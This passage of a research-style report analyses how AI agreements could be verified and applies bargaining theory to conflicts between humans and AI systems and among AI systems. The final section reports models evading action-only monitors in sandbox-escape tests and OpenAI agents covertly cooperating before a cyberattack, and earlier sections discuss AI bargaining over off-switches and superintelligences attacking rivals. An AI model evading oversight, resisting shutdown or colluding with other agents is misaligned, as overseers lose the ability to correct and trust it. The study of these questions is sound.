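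The last method would let a developer prove that it had followed a rule without showing anyone its model. A protected computer that both sides trusted could examine the model and report only whether it passed. A mathematical proof could also show that a computation followed certain steps, but producing one for a large training run would take far more computing power than the training itself. Protected hardware needs less computing power and is already on sale, but a developer that keeps it in its own building could tamper with it. In October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat such protections on Intel and AMD processors with less than $1,000 of equipment.

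| Method | What it can detect | How fast | What it exposes | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Missing or relocated chips | Days to months | The number and location of chips | Partly, for new chips |
| Data center inspection | Undeclared chips and forbidden connections | At the next visit | Site layout, security and some trade secrets | Yes, but no agreement provides for it |
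| Power monitoring | Whether a site is running, and how hard | Minutes with a meter | When the site is busy or idle | Yes for total use, not reliably for the type of work |
| Checks on computations | Large training runs on registered chips | Days to weeks | Little from snapshots, more when inspectors rerun training | Not against a state determined to cheat |
| Proofs that hide the model | Whether a declared model meets a rule | Hours to weeks | Very little if the protection holds | Only on a small scale or among parties that trust the hardware |

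*Approximate performance of five ways to verify an AI agreement.*

The inspection methods that work today expose relatively little but cannot show what a model is for, and methods that could reveal more without giving away secrets are not ready. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways. Three would use hardware in or attached to the chips, and three would rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. No single method would have to be excellent, because six independent methods that each caught 40 percent of violations would together catch about 95 percent. But Baker and colleagues found that much of the technology still had to be built or tested against serious attempts to defeat it.

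### Choosing what to limit

These proposals weaken the dead-zone argument without refuting it. Vaynman and Volpe are probably right that verifying a ban on military uses of AI would expose too much, because inspectors would have to tell military from civilian work. If an agreement instead limited all very large training runs, whatever their purpose, inspectors would need to know only how much computing a developer had done, much as the neutron detector showed only which missile was present.

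Such a rule would restrict medical research and business software along with weapons. Fujimoto and Benz therefore suggest monitoring compute only for military AI. They suspect that computing power predicts danger better in military systems than in AI generally, and call for research to test this. Their proposal would cost the economy less but bring back the problem of distinguishing military from civilian work, because a state could train a weapon's software in a commercial data center.

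Any limit on compute also weakens as software improves. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, then after two years a fixed limit would allow models that would have needed nine times the limit at the start. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more companies.

An agreement can also make cheating slower, which reduces how much inspectors need to see. In the first example, lengthening the breakout time from six months to 12 increased the chance of timely detection from 36 percent to 83 percent. To reach 83 percent without that change, inspectors would have to raise their monthly chance of detection from 20 percent to about 59 percent, which would probably require much more intrusive visits.

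The 2015 agreement with Iran limited uranium and centrifuges to lengthen the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb. For AI, states could similarly store surplus chips under seal or keep chips in small groups with only slow connections between them. A violator would then have to retrieve or rewire thousands of chips before starting a large training run, and inspectors could watch for that work without seeing any model. The drawback is that honest companies would also have slower data centers.

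Even a modest agreement could help an attacker, because a registry of chips could be used to choose targets. Satellites have already found the largest data centers, so the danger is greater for small sites and for the equipment that keeps a large one running. Two rivals might therefore agree to report the total number of chips in each region and give exact addresses only to inspectors chosen at random, though each state would still have to trust those inspectors.

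### Could a rival check Anthropic's delay?

Promises made by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on November 30, 2026 show how much outsiders could verify now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Smaller research projects would continue. Anthropic would also hold back general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

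A Chinese official might not be able to confirm the training delay by watching the New Carlisle data center that Anthropic uses. The chips there can serve customers or run smaller experiments while the large training run waits, so the site might use as much power as before. Inspectors could count every chip and still not know whether the large run had started. Only checks on the computations, or a proof about them, would show that, and neither is ready for use between rivals. Even if inspectors had a 20 percent chance of detecting a broken promise each month, they would have only about a 28 percent chance of catching it within six weeks.

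The official would have some reason to believe Amodei anyway. If the statement were false, many employees would know, and shareholders could sue, since Anthropic went public in November. A secret government project would face much less of this pressure. The stakes of this promise are also low. In a December response to Amodei's essay, the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

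The 14-day wait happens entirely inside the company, so outsiders would need a leak to learn of a violation. Of the three promises, a foreign government can easily check only the pause on general releases, because it can see whether a new model appears. But while Anthropic keeps this promise, foreign governments will know less about its progress.

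## What changes when the AI systems are themselves the rivals?

In the conflicts discussed so far, people decide whether to arm, inspect or attack, and AI is something they compete to build. Even the language models in the war games played national leaders. But an AI system with its own goals could become a rival to humans or to other AI systems. Nobody has seen such a rivalry, so most scholarship on it is theoretical.

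### Why humans and AI might fail to make a deal

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025), a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies the bargaining model of war to humans and AI systems. Goldstein considers systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can anticipate what others will do, and are about as powerful as humans. Weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain.

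One danger is that humans and AI systems would disagree about who would win a war between them. Scores on AI tests do not show how likely either side is to win, and there has never been such a war to learn from. The fighting might take place largely on computer networks, and biological weapons that could kill people might not harm software. AI systems can also act too fast for people to follow. Because they learn through training rather than from written rules, their developers often cannot predict what strategy they will use in a new situation.

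Shared uncertainty would not prevent a deal, since two sides that both put the odds of winning at fifty-fifty can still settle. Goldstein therefore gives reasons to expect the sides to disagree about the odds. AI systems may interpret the same evidence differently from people. Many people may assume that AI will always be an obedient tool, and so feel certain of victory. Each side would also have reason to bluff, and bluffs are harder to expose when neither side can measure the other's strength well.

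Only a large disagreement about who would win a war would rule out every deal between the humans and the AI systems. If war destroys a share d of everything at stake, no split satisfies both sides when their estimates of the humans' chance of winning differ by more than d ÷ (1 − d). If war would destroy 20 percent, that threshold is 25 percentage points. If it would destroy more than half, a deal is possible even if each side is certain it would win.

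That reassurance disappears if the AI has little use for what a war would destroy, such as cities. Suppose humans feel certain of winning but expect to lose half of what they value, so war is worth 0.5 to them. War is worth 0.54 to an AI that gives itself a 60 percent chance of winning and expects to lose only a tenth of what it values. These add up to 1.04, so no peaceful division of the total, which is 1, can give both sides as much as they expect from war.

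Goldstein also expects a commitment problem, because AI systems would probably keep getting stronger. More data and computing power tend to improve them steadily, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI could speed up the research that improves AI. Humans could not rely on a deal that the AI could renegotiate from a stronger position a year later. Sudden jumps in ability are the most dangerous, as in Fearon's theory.

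The two sides might also be bargaining over power itself. An off-switch that humans can use makes an AI weaker, and a right to improve itself makes it stronger. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right would shift some power to the AI. This is too pessimistic, since in Fearon's 1996 model states can bargain over shifts in power without fighting if the shifts are small. Humans might permit a modest improvement each year if they could measure it. The off-switch is harder to compromise on because it either works or doesn't, though an agreement could cover only some of an AI's copies.

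Keeping the war limited would be a further problem once fighting had begun. Human enemies often limit a war by observing conspicuous boundaries, such as not crossing a river or not using poison gas. Schelling called these boundaries focal points. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint then makes sense only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to show restraint too.

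Human enemies can expect restraint from each other because both have cities, civilians and prisoners to protect. AI systems may have none of these, and their data centers may stand inside human cities. The two sides could see each other's forces perfectly and still not know which limits the other would respect. Goldstein suggests separating civilian AI from military AI, publishing a list that matches each city to a computing cluster of equal value, or giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica.

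Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and hold property, so that both sides would lose valuable trade by fighting. By Powell's rule of thumb, a side that faces a 40-point shift attacks only if war would destroy less than about 29 percent of what is at stake. If the fighting would destroy 20 percent and the loss of trade another 10, that side has no reason to attack. But the protection would shrink if AI systems stopped needing anything humans could sell them, and a much stronger AI might ignore the courts. Salib and Goldstein say these rights are "not a panacea."

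A commenter on a forum version of Goldstein's paper, *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, doubted that there would be a single human side and a single AI side. Goldstein replied that AI systems need only act together well enough to gather the power to compete with states, and that they could fight a civil war without having a government. This answers the objection in principle, but different AI systems might still side with different countries, which would make the conflict look more like an ordinary war between states.

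Another reader disputed that "human level" covers a wide range of abilities. If AI went from too weak to threaten humanity to too strong to need a deal within six months, the bargaining model would apply only during those six months. This objection is harder to answer because the paper assumes a wide range without arguing for it at length. A third reader compared AI to a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with. Goldstein's definition excludes such systems, so the comparison does not refute the argument, but it does limit how many AI disasters the argument covers.

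### What software agents could show each other

Unlike governments, two AI systems might be able to let each other read the code that will determine what they do. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 why this matters, using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses 3. Whatever the other player does, a player loses 1 less by defecting, so both defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

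In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program that reads the other's code before choosing. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe the solution, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If one player submits this program, the other loses 1 by submitting an exact copy and at least 2 by submitting anything else, so the other can do no better than to copy it.

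Requiring an exact match is a fragile basis for peace, because one extra space in the code would lead to defection. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust program in 2019. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that ends after about 20 steps on average, when one of them cooperates outright. Each earlier step copies that move, so both programs cooperate even if their code differs.

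Readable code could remove the commitment problem behind preventive war. In the earlier example of a drop from 0.7 to 0.3, the declining state attacked because it couldn't trust its rival's promises. If the rival gave the declining state all of the first year's benefits, and the rival's code guaranteed that state at least 45 percent in every later year, peace would be worth at least 0.505 to the declining state, compared with 0.5 for war.

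The promise is reliable only if the system that acts later still runs the code on display. An agent might replace its code, or hand its weapons to a successor that never made the promise. Today's AI models are also hard to check, because someone with a copy can read the billions of numbers inside it but can't tell from them how the model will behave. The version of Clifton's agenda published by the Effective Altruism Foundation describes open code as an idealized form of mutual auditing and suggests the Treaty on Open Skies as a precedent. The treaty's aircraft could photograph only forces, but readable code would also show how an agent planned to use them.

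Tennenholtz's game has no private information, and DiGiovanni and Clifton study games that do. In their example, one country doesn't know whether a second country's army is strong or weak, or which of two places is the second country's weak point. Suppose the first country would gain 10 by striking the right place and lose 15 by striking the wrong one. Guessing would lose it 2.5 on average, so it strikes neither. An inspection that proved the second country's strength would also reveal its weak point.

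Rivals that can prove their strength usually do. The strongest go first, which makes those who stay silent look weaker, so the next strongest then have reason to prove theirs, and so on. Here, however, a strong country stays silent because proving its strength would expose its weak point. If its rival thinks it is unlikely to be strong, the rival makes a low offer, and the strong country fights. Coe and Vaynman found the same obstacle in arms inspections.

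DiGiovanni and Clifton give each agent a program that discloses the agent's secrets only after checking that the other side's program will settle on the agreed terms and not exploit any weak point the secrets reveal. If the check fails, the program discloses nothing to that side and punishes it. Each program bases its decision on the other's code, so neither has to wait for the other to disclose first. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such agents can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could expect while the others were punishing it, including every peaceful deal that meets this condition and wastes nothing.

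| What an agent can do | Cause of war it could remove | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Show the code that will govern its later actions | Commitment problems, if it cannot replace the code | Private information about strength |
| Prove a fact about itself | Private information about that fact | Commitment problems, and the risk that the proof exposes a weakness |
| Disclose facts only to a program that will not exploit them | Private information, even when disclosure would otherwise be dangerous | Disagreement over which deal to choose |

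*What software agents could do that states mostly cannot.*

DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current systems lack these abilities. The mathematics also helps humans less than it helps AI systems, because humans have no code they could use to prove that they won't switch an AI off. An AI might one day prove to humans that it will keep a promise, which would matter a great deal because in Goldstein's account the AI is the side growing stronger.

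### The race to commit first

Agents with open code can still choose among many peaceful deals, and they may choose incompatible ones. In Fearon's $100 game, where war is worth $30 to each player, both programs might refuse anything below $60. They would then fight even though each could read the other's code perfectly.

An agent that commits to a demand before its rival does may get its way, which is why Clifton worries about "commitment races," Daniel Kokotajlo's term. The agenda illustrates them with the game of Chicken. If both drivers swerve, neither gains or loses. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 10. When the drivers choose independently, in the symmetric equilibrium each drives straight 10 percent of the time and loses 0.1 on average. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel first gains 1 instead,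 but if both do so at the same moment, they crash.

Transparency discourages such a threat when it gives the rival enough warning to stop the preparations, but encourages it when the rival sees only the finished commitment. A rival that sees only the finished commitment has to give in, so the threat improves the first driver's result by 1.1. If the rival never sees the commitment and keeps driving straight 10 percent of the time, the first driver gains nothing. If the rival has an 80 percent chance of catching the preparations and stopping them, the average gain is 0.22, and a modest penalty for trying would remove it.

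A software agent might be able to commit by changing a few lines of its own code, leaving others far less time to catch it than if a state were building a doomsday device. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* counts any attempt to settle a dispute over resources as bargaining, including lawsuits and automated trading. Races to commit first are still conjecture, but if they occur, they may therefore begin in disputes much smaller than wars.

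### Three times that decide who survives

What if rival AI systems couldn't bargain at all? Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein posted a draft paper on an online forum that asks whether the first superintelligence would eliminate its rivals. In their model, a leading AI develops an attack as soon as it can, and a second AI develops a defense as soon as it can. Three times decide the result: how long the attack takes to develop, how long the defense takes, and how far the defender lags behind. The attack succeeds if

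attack time < lag + defense time.

The defender can start work only after the lag has passed, so its warning time is at most the attack time minus the lag.

| Attack time | Lag | Time left to defend | Defense time | Does the defender survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 15 | 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 60 | None (54 late) | 3 | No |
| 100 | 51 | 49 | 50 | No |
| 150 | 51 | 99 | 75 | Yes |

*Examples from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, with times read as days.*

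The last two rows show what happens if both AI systems have fewer resources, so that attack and defense each take 50% longer. Slowing both sides saves the defender because the lag stays the same. If scarce resources also lengthened the lag by 50%, the defender would have 73.5 days to complete a defense that takes 75, and it would lose.

A leader that can choose whether to attack also has to consider how bad failure would be. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 50. It should then attack if its chance of success is above 20 percent. If other AI systems would punish a failed attack so heavily that its value fell to 0, the threshold would rise to 60 percent. More rivals also make victory harder. An AI with a 92 percent chance of defeating each of five rivals, independently of the others, has only about a 66 percent chance of defeating them all.

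Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that AI systems should know less about one another. An AI that isn't sure it is ahead has to allow for a rival striking before the AI's own attack is ready, which makes defense more attractive. This conclusion is the opposite of the one from the detection game, in which better surveillance eventually brought peace. They differ because here the leader attacks a rival for being weak, like the opportunist in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

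However, uncertainty discourages attack only if a defense can be ready in time. Suppose an attack takes 5 days, a defense takes 20 and the follower is 3 days behind the leader. The follower's attack would arrive on day 8, before even the leader could finish a defense. An AI that expects its rival to attack would then do best to attack too, whether or not it is ahead, because it could not finish a defense in time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves suspect that attack will be faster than defense in cyberwarfare, at least at low levels of investment, so keeping AI systems ignorant of one another could be dangerous.

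The model also assumes that a single attack settles the contest and that a finished defense works forever. It rules out bargaining because the leader could take a concession and attack anyway, but code like Tennenholtz's might prevent that. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't think the model fits a war between AI and humanity, which would probably look more like a conventional war.

Whether humans should want the second AI to survive depends on how often the surviving AIs would fight, since humans could die in a war between AI systems even if some of them were allies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans should want it to survive. If each superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single winner leaves humanity with a 90 percent chance of having no ally, whereas among many survivors about one in ten would be on its side. Clifton notes that a single dominant AI would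 have fewer rivals to fight, but doubts that the matter is so simple.

### What have people observed?

The evidence so far concerns how well people can monitor AI systems, and it is not encouraging. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties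 are weakening faster than they had expected.

Suppose a monitor that reads a model's reasoning catches 80 percent of harmful plans, and a second monitor that sees only actions catches 40 percent of the rest. Together they miss 12 percent. If the first monitor caught only 40 percent, they would miss 36 percent. People would also have less warning, because the first monitor can catch a plan before the model acts on it.

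These tests measure what models can hide, often when a researcher has told them to. They do not show that any model is concealing its strength to bargain with humanity or attack it later. Overseers can also put copies of the same model through a staged crisis thousands of times, which no spy agency can do with a foreign president. That advantage shrinks if the model can tell that the crisis isn't real.

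There is also some evidence that AI agents can work together without permission. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, reported that OpenAI's agents were communicating and collaborating before their July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This weakens the objection that AI systems could never act as one side. But cooperating on a cyberattack is much easier than staying united through a negotiation with a government, and no group of AI systems has done the latter.

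The theory of open code requires agents that others can read, but current models are becoming harder for people to read. AI systems might eventually understand one another better than people understand them. They could then see enough of one another to make deals among themselves, while humans would have to guess what the systems were planning, like the rival with poor surveillance in the detection game. No experiment has yet shown that advanced AI systems can read one another this well.
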